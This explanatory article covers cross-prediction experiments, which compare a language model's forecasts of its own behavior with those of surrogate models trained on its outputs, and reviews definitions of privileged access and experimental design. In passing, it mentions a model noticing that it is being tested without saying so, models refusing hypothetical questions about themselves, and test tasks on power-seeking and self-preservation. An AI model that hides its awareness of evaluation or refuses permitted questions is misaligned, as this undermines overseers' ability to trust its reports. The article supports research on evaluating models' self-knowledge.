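# Cross-Prediction: Forecasting a Language Model's Behavior with Other Models Trained on Its Outputs

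## Forecasting a model by asking it or by training another model

Cross-prediction tests whether a language model has information about its own behavior that another model could not get by studying its answers. Both models predict how the first will respond to a new prompt. If the first model predicts more accurately than the second when both have the same evidence, it may have information that the second lacks.

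In a typical item, a model has to continue a short list of animals, "sheep, lion, cow". Two predictors must name the second character of the continuation without seeing it. If the model continues with "bear", the correct forecast is "e". One predictor is the same model, which must answer without writing down the animal first. The other is a different model trained on thousands of the first model's past answers, none of which were responses to lists of animals.

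Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the first full experiment of this kind in *Looking Inward*. The *target* is the model whose behavior two predictors try to forecast. One predictor, the *surrogate* or cross-trained model, is a different model trained on records of the target's behavior. The other, the *self-predictor*, is the target itself after training on the same records. The *self-prediction advantage* is the self-predictor's accuracy minus the surrogate's, measured on the same target and the same new prompts.

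### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A language model processes text as tokens, each a short word or a fragment of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probabilities of the model's possible responses make up its *output distribution*. A forecast of the model's answer is therefore a forecast of a random draw, and some distributions favor one response more heavily than others.

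The *sampling temperature* controls how lopsided. If the model gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the probability of drawing it is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At *T* = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the top-scoring token, and "temperature 0" means, by convention, that the software always picks that token.

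The best forecast can depend on the sampling temperature, even when the model and prompt stay the same. Suppose that after "sheep, lion, cow" a model at temperature 1 gives "bear" 40% of the time, "cat" 35% and "bat" 25%, and that each word is a single token. A forecaster has to predict the second character of the response. At temperature 0 the model always writes "bear", so the right forecast is "e". At temperature 1 the best forecast is "a", because the model writes "cat" or "bat" 60% of the time. An experimenter therefore has to fix the temperature before scoring forecasts. Binder and colleagues tested predictors against the target's response at temperature 0 and against its whole distribution of behavior at temperature 1.

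### The prompt and the question about the prompt

Each item has two versions. The *object-level prompt* is the ordinary request, to which the target simply responds. The *hypothetical question* quotes that request and asks how the target would respond to it, without letting it respond first. What the question asks for is a *behavior property*, some feature of the response that a program can check. Binder and colleagues used a range of them:

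| Object-level prompt | Target's response | Hypothetical question asks | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the sentence "Early in 1931, the" | "Kingdom of Nejd" | What is the second character? | "i" |
| Give the next number after 1, 4, 6 | 2 | Is it even or odd? | even |
| Pick the source of the oxygen that photosynthesis produces, from options A to D | A | Would the answer be B or D? | no |
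| Choose whether a business should raise its prices | A, raise them | Is this the more wealth-seeking option? | yes |

If the question asked for the response itself, a model could get full marks by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked the following" and responding to the quoted prompt as usual. Asking for a property of the response prevents this, since the correct output is now "i" where the ordinary response would begin with "Kingdom".

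The self-predictor also has to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Otherwise it could write out its response and read the second letter off it, which would be observing the response instead of forecasting it. Binder and colleagues gave a different reason, which was that they expected basic introspection not to depend on written reasoning. They left combining the two for later work.

Second characters are trivial, but they make good test items because they are easy to check and hardly anyone has written down which letter a particular model tends to put second when it continues a list of animals. A question such as "Which company made you?" would be a poor item because a model can get the answer from its training text or its instructions, and so can anyone else.

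### Finetuning and held-out data

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers first set by training the model on a very large body of text. *Finetuning* is a much shorter round of further training on chosen examples. Each example pairs an input with a desired reply, and training adjusts the weights to make that reply more probable. Low-rank adaptation is a form of finetuning that uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of numbers to add to them.

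For cross-prediction, the training examples come from the target's behavior. For example, researchers ask the target which country comes next after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and it answers "Togo". They then write a training example whose input asks what the second character of the target's response to that prompt would be, and whose desired reply is "o". Binder and colleagues used 30,000 examples per model, drawn from several kinds of task and several behavior properties. The self-predictor is the target finetuned on such a set, and the surrogate is another model finetuned on a set of the same size and make-up, also about the target. The surrogate has no access to the target's weights, so it relies on the target's behavior in these examples and whatever it already knew about language and the world.

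The test must use items that neither predictor saw in training. A model trained on the Laos example can reproduce "o" from memory, so a correct answer would show only that it had memorized the example. Researchers can hold back individual prompts, such as other lists of countries, or entire kinds of task. Holding back entire kinds of task makes the test harder, because what a predictor learned from one kind may not help on another. Binder and colleagues did this, training on six datasets and testing on six others, including animal lists. The surrogate in the opening example therefore has to infer how the target continues a list of animals from the target's behavior on other tasks.

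The self-predictor has the same problem, except that the model making the forecast will also produce the response. The experiment measures whether the model can use this in its forecast.

### Reasons for running the comparison

People already ask models about themselves, but it is hard to tell how much an accurate answer shows about a model's self-knowledge. Suppose a model says it would keep to a correct answer when a user pushes back, and it does. Someone familiar with AI assistants might have predicted this without asking the model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, argue that earlier research on stated and actual behavior lacked this kind of baseline, a prediction made without consulting the model under test. Without one, researchers cannot separate a model's knowledge of itself from its general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

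A surrogate is a more demanding version of that reference point because it was trained on the target's outputs. If it forecasts as well as the self-predictor, someone with the records didn't need the target's statements about itself to predict those items. If it does worse, the statements may contain information that the records lack, though a surrogate can also fail for more ordinary reasons.

This matters to people who hope to learn about models by interviewing them. Binder and colleagues explained the motive for their work by saying that potentially one "could just ask a model about its beliefs and goals". Such questions are very different from predicting the second letter of "bear". But if a model can't predict its own next word better than another model trained on its outputs, there is little reason to trust what it says about its goals, which nobody can check.

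Surrogates also matter to anyone who needs to forecast the behavior of a model that they cannot run, or cannot run in the situation that worries them. An outside auditor may have logs of a system's past responses but no access to the system. Developers have access, but their behavioral evaluations cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may encounter, as Blandfort and Pawar note. Long tasks that involve tools and several parties are expensive to build and hard to measure faithfully. A surrogate that forecasts well from records would be useful in these cases whether or not the target can predict its own behavior.

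In every item described so far, anyone who can query the target could run the prompt instead of forecasting the result. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Would this change your answer?*, which tests whether a predictor can judge if a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. They write that doing well on the test is "not useful in itself", but argue that explanations of a model matter most where nothing else can check them, such as when someone wants to know whether a model recognized that it was being tested and never mentioned it. Such a question has no answer key, so the best available substitute is a set of questions of similar form that do have one.

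As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, the strength of that defense depends on how much the checkable questions have in common with the uncheckable ones. A method that fails where the answers are known deserves little trust where they aren't, but success on second characters and multiple-choice answers is not enough to establish that trust.

### Where the method came from

The idea grew out of work on whether models can estimate how likely their answers are to be correct. In May 2022 Lin, Hilton and Evans, in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers, for example "90% confidence". Two months later Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at the AI company Anthropic to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would get it right.

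Kadavath and colleagues saw that a model could score well on this task by learning how hard a question is in general, when they wanted it to learn whether it knows the answer itself. Hard trivia is hard for nearly everyone, so a model could forecast its own failures quite well with no information about itself. To distinguish these two possibilities, they took two models with the same architecture and different training text, recorded which trivia questions each could answer, and finetuned each model on its own record and, separately, on the other's. This small side experiment has all the parts of a cross-prediction test, although the only behavior it covers is whether a model answers a question correctly.

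Ethan Perez, a co-author of the Anthropic study, proposed a more speculative experiment that also compares a model with an outside predictor in a 2022 blog post, *A Test for Language Model Consciousness*. Researchers would train a model to answer checkable questions about itself, including what it would say or do in a given context, confirm that it can answer new ones, and then ask whether it has experiences. The model would have to outperform a different model finetuned on the same questions. Doing so would make it more likely that the model was using its own internal representations rather than making "smart guesses that an external observer could make". Perez did not expect models at the time to do well enough for the test to be feasible.

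Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, developed the proposal at length. They considered models' statements about themselves at the time almost useless as evidence. A model that outputs "I am in pain" was trained on text in which countless people wrote the same, and the people who rated its replies during training may have rewarded or discouraged such statements. They suggested training models on many kinds of questions with known answers, including "What would your response to question Q be?", and holding out whole categories for testing. They also wanted to restrict two ways a model could score well without introspection: learning facts about itself from outside text, and generating many outputs and drawing conclusions from them. One control they described compares the trained model with a version of itself trained only on questions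 about the outside world, rather than with a different model.

Meanwhile, other researchers had begun asking existing models hypothetical questions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Rudolf Laine and colleagues with testing how well several models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, could predict their own outputs.

In October 2024 Binder and colleagues, a team that included Perez, Long and Owain Evans of the GPT-3 confidence study, combined these earlier ideas. They set aside the question of consciousness and tested whether a model could predict its own behavior better than another model could. They used three of OpenAI's GPT models and a Llama model from Meta as targets, and trained other models from the same group to forecast each one. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes this as a test for "a predictive advantage over an equally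 informed external model". By August 2026 Karvonen and colleagues were calling the comparison of self-trained and cross-trained models "the standard test" for privileged access, a model's use of information about itself that an equally informed observer does not have.

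## What would count as information only the target has

Suppose a self-predictor gets 50% of new items right and a surrogate gets 36%. The argument from that gap to privileged access runs as follows:

1. Both predictors saw the same evidence about the target.
2. Both can use that evidence equally well.
3. The target predicts its own behavior better than the surrogate does.
4. So the target uses something outside that evidence.

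Karvonen and colleagues reason in the opposite direction, from privileged access to a gap. Because both models learn from the same evidence, they argue, a target with privileged access should outperform the surrogate, so a tie would be evidence against privileged access. Inferring privileged access from a gap requires the converse, that only privileged access would have produced the gap, and this depends on the first two premises.

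Splitting the gap in two makes this easier to see. Let *A*\* be the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach from the records and general knowledge alone. Then

$$A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{surrogate}} = (A_{\text{self}} - A^*) + (A^* - A_{\text{surrogate}})$$

Only the first bracket, if it is positive, is evidence of information that the records lack. The second measures how far the surrogate falls short of *A*\*. If *A*\* is 52%, that shortfall accounts for the whole 14-point gap, but if *A*\* is 40%, it accounts for only four points, and the other ten need another explanation.

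Nobody can measure *A*\* directly, but each surrogate's accuracy is a lower bound on it. A finding of privileged access may therefore reflect a weak surrogate, and a better one can overturn it. A tie is also inconclusive, because the target might be using its internal state to reach answers that the surrogate gets from the records.

### How the premises can fail

Two predictors trained on identical records may still have unequal evidence, because each also has what it learned earlier. The target's original training data, for example, might have included text about the target. To check for this, Binder and colleagues tested their models before training them to predict themselves, and found them little better than a baseline of always guessing the target's most common answer. This makes it unlikely that the target's advantage came from self-knowledge it could already use, but it is weaker evidence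 against self-knowledge that the target could apply to such odd questions only after practice.

Sometimes the target clearly has information that the other models lack. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares models' explanations of their own behavior with explanations written by models from other families, and finds that the self-explanations are more useful for predicting what the model will do. But most of the models explaining themselves had reasoned in writing before they answered, and the models from other families never saw that reasoning. The Gemma 3 models, which don't reason this way, also showed an advantage, so the hidden reasoning can't explain all of the results. It is unclear how much of the advantage it explains in the models that do reason this way.

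In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models to forecast their own behavior and one another's, such as the *k*th word of a response. On average, the models forecast themselves better than other models forecast them (p = 0.021). However, the researchers chose tasks on which models tend to respond differently, and they did not train the other models on the target's responses. The result therefore gives little evidence of how well other models would forecast the target after such training.

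Equal skill is harder to establish than equal evidence. A surrogate might lose because it is the weaker model, so Binder and colleagues also swapped the roles, training model A to forecast B and model B to forecast A. If each model forecasts itself better than the other does, greater general ability can't explain the results. Swapping the roles can't rule out the possibility that every model learns more easily from behavior like its own. They also gave one surrogate more and more examples until its accuracy leveled off. More of the same data would probably not have helped that surrogate, though a different learner might have done better with the same examples.

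The surrogate's training is also odd because its prompts ask what "you" would respond, but the correct answers describe another model. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to overcome this mismatch, and they report that early experiments supported this expectation.

Training a model to forecast itself slightly changes its ordinary responses, so the claim that the target predicts itself better than a surrogate does can be mistaken. Binder and colleagues therefore trained the surrogate on the target's responses from after the target's own training, so that both predictors were forecasting the same model. If the target's training also made those responses easier to forecast, part of its success would come from the change in its responses.

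### What the definitions require

Researchers disagree about which outside predictor the target has to outperform. Naphade and colleagues define introspection without reference to one. They write a model's behavior as a policy π(*a*|*s*), the probability of each next word *a* given the text *s*, and count a model as introspective about a function *f* if it can accurately compute *f*(π(*a*|*s*), *s*) without written reasoning. If *f* picks out the second word of the response, a model that correctly names its second word qualifies, even if anyone could have guessed it. They use other models only to test whether such success reflects inside information.

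Binder and colleagues build the outsider in. On their definition, a model M1 knows a fact by introspection if two things hold:

- M1 reports the fact correctly when asked.
- A stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report it.

M2 may use the data for finetuning or read it in its prompt. They give three examples. The fact that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 does not count, because many models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably doesn't count either, because it is likely to appear in the training data or the prompt. Whether "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" counts depends on the model's training. If that training included a lot of negative feedback on such problems, another model could draw the same conclusion from it. If not, the knowledge could be introspective.

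In their experiment, Binder and colleagues give the surrogate examples of the target's behavior instead of the full training data specified in their definition. They assume that the two are roughly equivalent for this purpose.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* calls this definition too weak because it does not exclude a model that learns about itself by reading its own outputs. The objection is only partly right, because M2 can draw the same inference if the outputs are already in the question. But if M1 writes a response after receiving the question and then inspects it, M2 has nothing comparable to inspect, and the definition would count the result as introspection. Binder and colleagues prevent this in their experiment by forbidding written reasoning, but their definition still allows it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* also proposes reserving "introspection"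 for access to current internal states and calling knowledge of the form "given this prompt, I would respond that way" self-modeling.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reject a looser definition of introspection, under which any accurate self-report counts if the internal state helped cause it. An experimenter could take a sleeping person's temperature and show them the thermometer when they wake. The person could then report a fever correctly, and the fever would have caused the report, but nobody would call this introspection, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

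By their own definition, a model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method a third party without inside knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. Because the limit is on computation, a third party's slower hardware doesn't give the model an advantage.

To show the difference, they had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence and then judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The judgments followed the style of the sentence, whatever the real setting. Models asked for a "crazy" sentence nearly always answered "high", and models asked for a factual one answered "low". Other models, given the prompt and the sentence, judged the temperature as well as the writer did, but no model did better than chance. This comparison needed no training because the other models could see everything the writer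 had written. Temperature is also a hard test of self-knowledge, because the software applies it after the network has computed its scores. A model's only clue is how improbable the chosen words were under those scores.

The limit on the third party's computation creates a problem for cross-prediction. A third party who can query the target could run the prompt about sheep and lions and read off the second letter. That takes about as much computation as the target's forecast, and at temperature 0 it is always right. Song and colleagues allow the third party to prompt the model, which is why they exclude a model that guesses its temperature from its own text. Yet they also cite Binder and colleagues as having found evidence of privileged self-access. These positions are consistent only if the third party cannot run the target in the second case. Forecasts of long responses would qualify more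 easily, since one word of forecast could replace hundreds of words of output, but Binder and colleagues' models failed at those forecasts.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that introspection requires privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. It adds a second condition, second-order computation, which requires the report to come from a representation *about* another representation. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold could be perfectly reliable without meeting this condition, because it only checks the number and prints a fixed sentence. Similarly, a model that classifies the sentiment of a review uses its internal states without representing them as its own.

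No self-prediction advantage, however large, could show that this second condition is met. A model might compute its response internally and read the second letter off it, which would give it privileged access without any second-order computation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* offers no direct test for second-order computation and argues that the evidence would ultimately have to include a model's internal workings. Whether the condition is met matters a great deal for claims about self-awareness, but much less to someone who only wants to know whether to trust the forecast.

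### Four surrogates and one target

Imagine training four surrogates on the same records of one target. The first surrogate is an unrelated model from another company. Another belongs to the target's family but is a different size. A third started from the same base model, meaning the network as it stood before its developer finetuned it into an assistant. The last is an exact copy of the target. Here are some invented scores:

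| Surrogate | Accuracy | Self-predictor's accuracy | Self-prediction advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 36% | 50% | 14 points |
| Same family | 41% | 50% | 9 points |
| Same base model | 46% | 50% | 4 points |
| Exact copy | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The last row shows zero by construction, because a copy of the target trained on the target's records *is* the self-predictor, apart from any randomness in training. But the target is the same in every row. If it used its internal state in the comparison with the unrelated model, it also did so in the comparison with the copy. In that case, the copy tied because it has the same internal state.

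A distant surrogate may predict the target's behavior less accurately than the target does for ordinary reasons, such as having learned different associations between words. A close surrogate removes many of those reasons but also shares more of whatever the target might be consulting, so the two could tie even if the target has real access to itself. The size of the gap always depends on both models. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a similar range of models to explain one target's internal features, and some close relatives did about as well as the target.

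Li and colleagues avoid part of the problem by hypothesizing only that models trained to explain their own computations do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. A gap in accuracy then confirms the hypothesis whatever its cause, but "privileged access" no longer implies much about how the target produced its explanations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* replies that such an advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own internal format and another model has to learn to translate it.

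Someone with a copy of the target can also run the new prompt on it and read the response before forecasting, which the records alone don't allow. At temperature 0 this forecast is always right, so nothing about the target's responses is hidden from an outsider who has a copy.

Binder and colleagues illustrate human introspection with Alice, who sits in class thinking about her unwell grandmother while the people around her have no idea. Nobody can copy Alice and question the copy, but a language model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can rerun the model's computation or inspect it partway through.

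"An outsider cannot learn this" is therefore an incomplete claim about a language model. It has to specify at least three things:

- **Data:** how many of the target's responses the outsider has, to which prompts, and whether it can ask for more.
- **Computing budget:** how much computation it may spend on training and on each forecast.
- **Access:** whether it sees only text, or also output probabilities, internal activations or the weights.

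Read literally, Binder and colleagues' definition gives M2 everything the target was trained on and permits finetuning, which with enough computing power might bring M2 close to the copy. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, restrict access instead. They call a quantity privileged if the model's internal states encode it but an outsider who sees only the model's input and output texts can't reliably recover it. They used this definition in an experiment on whether models can control their activations. The model received a score computed from its activations while repeating one fixed sentence, so that the wording could not reveal what was being scored. Any control the models showed was small and inconsistent.

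*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes privileged information as "not reliably recoverable from external behavioural analysis alone". This doesn't specify how much behavioral analysis is allowed, which could mean anything from reading a hundred old responses to running the target on the very prompt in question. The limit is often obvious when there is a practical purpose. An auditor who has only a log of responses needs to know what the target can add to it, whether or not the developer could find that out by other means.

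### A hard case: preferences planted at random

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that nobody could guess from common sense. They finetuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, each with its own kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and for each attribute the researchers drew a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and +100. The character always picked the option with the higher total

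$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i o_i$$

where *o*ᵢ is the option's value on attribute *i*, put on a common scale. If floor area has a weight of +60 and ceiling height −40, Macbeth likes large condos with low ceilings. The models trained on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all, and never saw the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues estimated what the models had learned by collecting 50 new choices per character and applying logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how strongly each attribute affects a choice between two options. The estimated weights correlated with the planted weights at *r* = .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

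The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations where they made no choices, how heavily they were weighing each attribute. These reports correlated with the estimated weights at .54 and .50. Reports from the same models without the finetuning barely correlated with those weights (.10 and −.01). When the researchers trained the finetuned models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to .74 and .75.

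The models could report something that untrained outsiders could not guess. But those outsiders had never seen the 5,000 choices, so the comparison rules out common sense as the source without testing whether outsiders with the same evidence could do as well. A full surrogate would also train on the choices, and would then probably acquire the same preferences. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are already two such models. Both models' weights follow the planted ones, so GPT-4o-mini's reports about itself would presumably be informative about GPT-4o as well.

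The regression is an outsider of another kind. It has no access to the models' internals and recovers the weights from their choices. It also supplies the estimates against which Plunkett and colleagues scored the reports, so by this measure a report could at best equal it. Whether the reports show privileged access depends on which outsider one has in mind:

| Standard | What the outsider may use | Do the planted weights qualify? |
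|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | The target's training data | Probably not: the training choices reveal them |
| Song and colleagues | Any process of equal or lower computational cost | Unclear: depends on how few choices the regression needs |
| Aoki and colleagues | Input and output texts | Only if the texts exclude the model's choices |
| *Can LLMs Introspect?*, privileged access | The input in a single conversation | Yes |
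| *Can LLMs Introspect?*, second-order computation | No outsider involved | Unknown |

The entry for Song and colleagues depends on the resources an outsider is allowed. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports per character, whereas the regression used 50 choices. With roughly the resources needed for ten reports, an outsider could collect only a dozen or so choices. That is little evidence for estimating five separate weights, so the outsider might well do worse than the model's own account.

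Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspected. The finetuning that planted the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them correctly, and a model could then retrieve the description without examining how it decides. One way to look for more than retrieval would be to check whether a model's reports follow its own deviations from the planted weights. The estimated weights differ somewhat from the planted ones, partly because the regression is imprecise and partly, no doubt, because the models learned imperfectly. Such reports would contain information that the 5,000 training choices do not, though an outsider could still find it by sampling enough new choices.

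## How to run a cross-prediction test

Researchers pick two models and collect responses from one of them, the target. They turn the responses into questions, hold some back, train both models on the rest, and score both on the held-out questions. Then they swap the models' roles and repeat the procedure. Because the target's responses supply both the training examples and the answer key, an early mistake carries through to the final score. The usual template is the experiment by Binder and colleagues, though later groups changed parts of it, sometimes for good reasons.

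### Picking the pair

Binder and colleagues looked for models that behave differently on the test tasks but otherwise have similar abilities. When two models behave alike, the surrogate can forecast the target well by forecasting what it would do itself. If the two models' responses have the same second character on 90% of prompts, a surrogate that predicts its own second character perfectly scores 90%, and the target can lead by at most ten points. Before training anything, researchers can check for this by running both models on the test prompts and counting the matches.

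Blandfort and Pawar forecast rates of behavior instead of single responses, and they estimate how much of a behavior is specific to one model. They correlate the model's rates across situations with the average rates of other models. After allowing for measurement noise, they count the variation that the average doesn't explain as model-specific. This share was about 4% for accuracy in different exam subjects, because models mostly do worse on the same subjects, and about 97% on evaluations of whether a customer-service agent breaks company policy. A tie between self-predictor and surrogate on exam subjects would therefore be weak evidence against self-knowledge, because so little of the behavior is model-specific. The share is an upper limit on what self-knowledge could explain, because a model may be unable to report some of what distinguishes it from other models.

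Finding models of similar ability is harder. The targets that Binder and colleagues used ranged from GPT-3.5 to the much stronger GPT-4o. Karvonen and colleagues paired Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, which both have about eight billion weights. Models of the same size can still differ in skill, so researchers need to swap the predictor and target roles even when the sizes match.

The tester must also be able to finetune both models. If a developer doesn't let outside testers finetune a model, those testers can train a surrogate to forecast it but have no self-predictor to compare with the surrogate.

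### Collecting and filtering the responses

The target responds to each object-level prompt in a separate conversation from its forecast. Binder and colleagues generated up to 3,000 prompts per task, recorded the target's response at temperature 0, and picked 1,000 prompts pseudo-randomly for the training set.

Collecting one response per prompt keeps the number of queries low, and setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness. OpenAI's models can still respond differently to the same prompt at temperature 0, probably as a side effect of how the servers batch requests. Temperature 0 is also a setting that many users never encounter.

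Karvonen and colleagues measured how often a behavior occurred with and without a prompt edit, sampling 10 responses per prompt for training data and 30 for test data. They counted an edit as changing the behavior if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. They discarded edits that fell in between. This method makes the labels reliable, but it needs many samples and leaves out borderline cases, which are probably the hardest to forecast.

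Some replies are unusable. A model may refuse to speculate about itself, or write a whole word when the question asks for one character. Binder and colleagues applied two rules:

- If the target does not comply with the object-level prompt, the item drops out, because no forecast of it could be correct.
- If a predictor does not comply with the hypothetical question, its forecast counts as wrong.

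Without the second rule, a predictor's score would depend on which questions it refused. Binder and colleagues considered that a model might refuse when it is certain of its own behavior, though they saw no sign of this.

Finetuned predictors almost always comply, so these rules hardly affect the comparison between self-predictor and surrogate. They matter more for scores from before training, because models without finetuning refused about half of the hypothetical questions and every refusal counted as an error. This makes low accuracy before training weaker evidence that the target had no usable knowledge of itself. Reporting the refusal rate next to the accuracy would show how many errors were refusals.

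### Choosing what to ask about

A good behavior property is one that a program can read off the response, but that a model can't supply just by responding to the quoted prompt. Binder and colleagues asked for:

- the first, second or third character
- the first, second or third word
- whether the response starts with a vowel
- whether a number is even or odd
- whether a choice fits a description, such as "wealth-seeking"
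- whether a choice is among certain listed options.

The first word of a response isn't always a suitable property to predict. When the prompt asks for the next animal in a list, the first word is usually the whole response. A target that ignored the words "suppose you were asked" and simply named an animal would be scored as correct, while a surrogate that did the same would name its own animal, which may differ from the target's. The target would then outscore the surrogate without having forecast anything. Researchers who include such items should report them separately and check that the target's advantage remains without them. Binder and colleagues break down their results by property.

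Some properties are too hard for most models to predict. In early trials, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict the name of the main character in a story, the length of a text and the sentiment of a film review. Most did no better than the most-common-answer baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the target's most frequent response to that type of question. Binder and colleagues left these properties out, because a property that a model can't predict at all can't be used to show that it has an advantage in predicting itself. This is reasonable, but it limits any conclusion to properties that suit self-prediction. If researchers look only at the self-predictor's scores when deciding what to drop, they might also discard properties that the surrogate predicts better, which could bias the comparison.

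It also helps if the property depends on the response alone, a criterion Blandfort and Pawar use to sort their evaluations. Whether a model picks option B is such a property. Correctness also depends on the answer key, so a model could predict its own answer exactly and still be wrong about whether that answer is correct.

Finally, the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. Binder and colleagues ended their questions with instructions such as "Respond only with that character". Karvonen and colleagues switched off their models' reasoning modes and trained them to answer with a single token, Yes or No.

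### Splitting by task and by prompt

The six training and six test datasets that Binder and colleagues used cover four types of prompt:

| Type of prompt | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a text | Wikipedia sentences | Story sentences |
| Give the next item | Countries; colors | Animals; English words |
| Choose between two courses of action | Seeking wealth; seeking power | Short-term gain; self-preservation |
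| Answer an exam question | ARC (school science) | MMLU (many subjects) |

Each test dataset closely resembles one of the training datasets and tests the same properties. For example, a predictor trained to identify the second character of a country's name is tested on the second character of an animal's name. The predictor can't succeed by memorizing answers, but this takes much less generalization than going from second characters to how a model behaves in a long negotiation.

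If researchers hold out only individual prompts rather than whole tasks, the surrogate can learn the target's habits on the test task, such as a tendency to name lions. If the target still predicts its own behavior more accurately, the surrogate's lower accuracy is harder to attribute to a change of task.

Splitting by task makes memorized habits less useful, but it also requires both predictors to generalize. The target may generalize better for ordinary reasons, because the new behavior is its own and resembles its habits of association. Running both kinds of split, as Binder and colleagues did, is therefore worthwhile.

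Researchers who compare several prompts or training settings need a third portion of data for choosing among them. Otherwise they will tend to pick whichever setting happened to score well on the test items. Blandfort and Pawar made their choices on a development set, wrote down their main claims in advance, and scored the test set once. They also kept one evaluation out of all tuning to check that tuning wasn't responsible for the results.

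### Training both predictors

Both predictors should learn from the same examples about the target. Binder and colleagues used roughly 30,000, depending on how often the target refused, and showed each predictor every example only once to reduce the risk of memorization. They finetuned Llama with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added numbers. They set the rank, which determines how many numbers are added, to 32 and updated the numbers after every 16 examples. OpenAI's finetuning service, whose method is undisclosed, updated the GPT models after every 20 examples.

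A GPT predictor and a Llama predictor differ in how they were trained as well as in the underlying model. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by finetuning two open models themselves, on the same 23,944 examples and with the same settings. The comparison can still be unfair, since a learning rate that suits Qwen may suit Llama less well. One remedy is to try the same number of settings for each predictor on the development set and keep the best.

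The surrogate also needs enough examples, which researchers can check by adding more until its accuracy stops rising.

#### Which version of the target to forecast

Because self-prediction training changes the target's behavior, Binder and colleagues trained the two predictors in sequence:

1. They collected responses from the original target.
2. They finetuned the target on questions about those responses, which produced the self-predictor.
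3. They collected new responses to the object-level prompts from the self-predictor.
4. They finetuned the surrogate on questions about the new responses.
5. They tested both predictors on the self-predictor's responses to held-out prompts.

Without the third step, the surrogate would have learned from the target's original responses. If self-prediction training had changed 10% of those responses, even a surrogate that had learned the original target perfectly would mispredict many of the changed responses. The self-predictor might then seem to have better information about the target only because the surrogate's training data was out of date.

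This sequence should slightly favor the surrogate, which trains on the behavior that the test will measure, while the target trained on the slightly different behavior of its earlier version. Binder and colleagues accept this imbalance because it can't explain a lead for the target, although it could hide a small one.

The alternative is to keep the target's answers fixed. Li and colleagues treated the target as a fixed model and finetuned only the model that explains it. Karvonen and colleagues likewise took both training and test answers from the original target. This is simpler and gives both predictors the same examples. However, unless training also preserves its ordinary behavior, the self-predictor becomes a modified copy predicting the model it was before finetuning.

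This matters more when training changes the model's behavior a lot. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to answer questions about their own behavior, using answers computed once from the original model. In a separate run, they periodically recomputed the answers from the current model and found no significant difference in performance. But Blandfort and Pawar found that finetuning changed the behavior they were forecasting enough that a model's predictions could partly describe how it behaved before finetuning. Researchers can measure the change by running the target on the same prompts before and after training.

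#### Addressing the surrogate as "you"

The questions address the surrogate as "you", so unlike the self-predictor, it may have to learn to ignore what it would do itself.

To test whether the word "you" held the surrogate back, researchers replaced it with "another model" and trained GPT-4o to forecast GPT-4 again. Its accuracy rose from 34.9% to 35.7%, which they did not consider a significant improvement. GPT-4 forecast itself with 48.6% accuracy, so the wording can explain very little of the gap between the two models. Binder and colleagues ran this check on only one pair of models, and a surrogate that is weaker or trained on less data might be more sensitive to the pronoun.

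Another option is to refer to the target by an arbitrary name for both predictors. The wording would then be the same for both, but the target might no longer treat the question as being about itself, so the experiment would partly measure whether it recognizes the name.

Researchers can check which model a surrogate is forecasting by comparing its forecasts with both the target's responses and its own. If the forecasts match the surrogate's own responses better, training probably hasn't stopped it from basing forecasts on its own behavior.

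### Baselines

An accuracy figure means little unless you know what always guessing the same answer would score. Binder and colleagues calculate this baseline from the most common answer, separately for each target, task and property. If a target continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" scores 80%. They count a self-predictor that does no better than the baseline as a failure.

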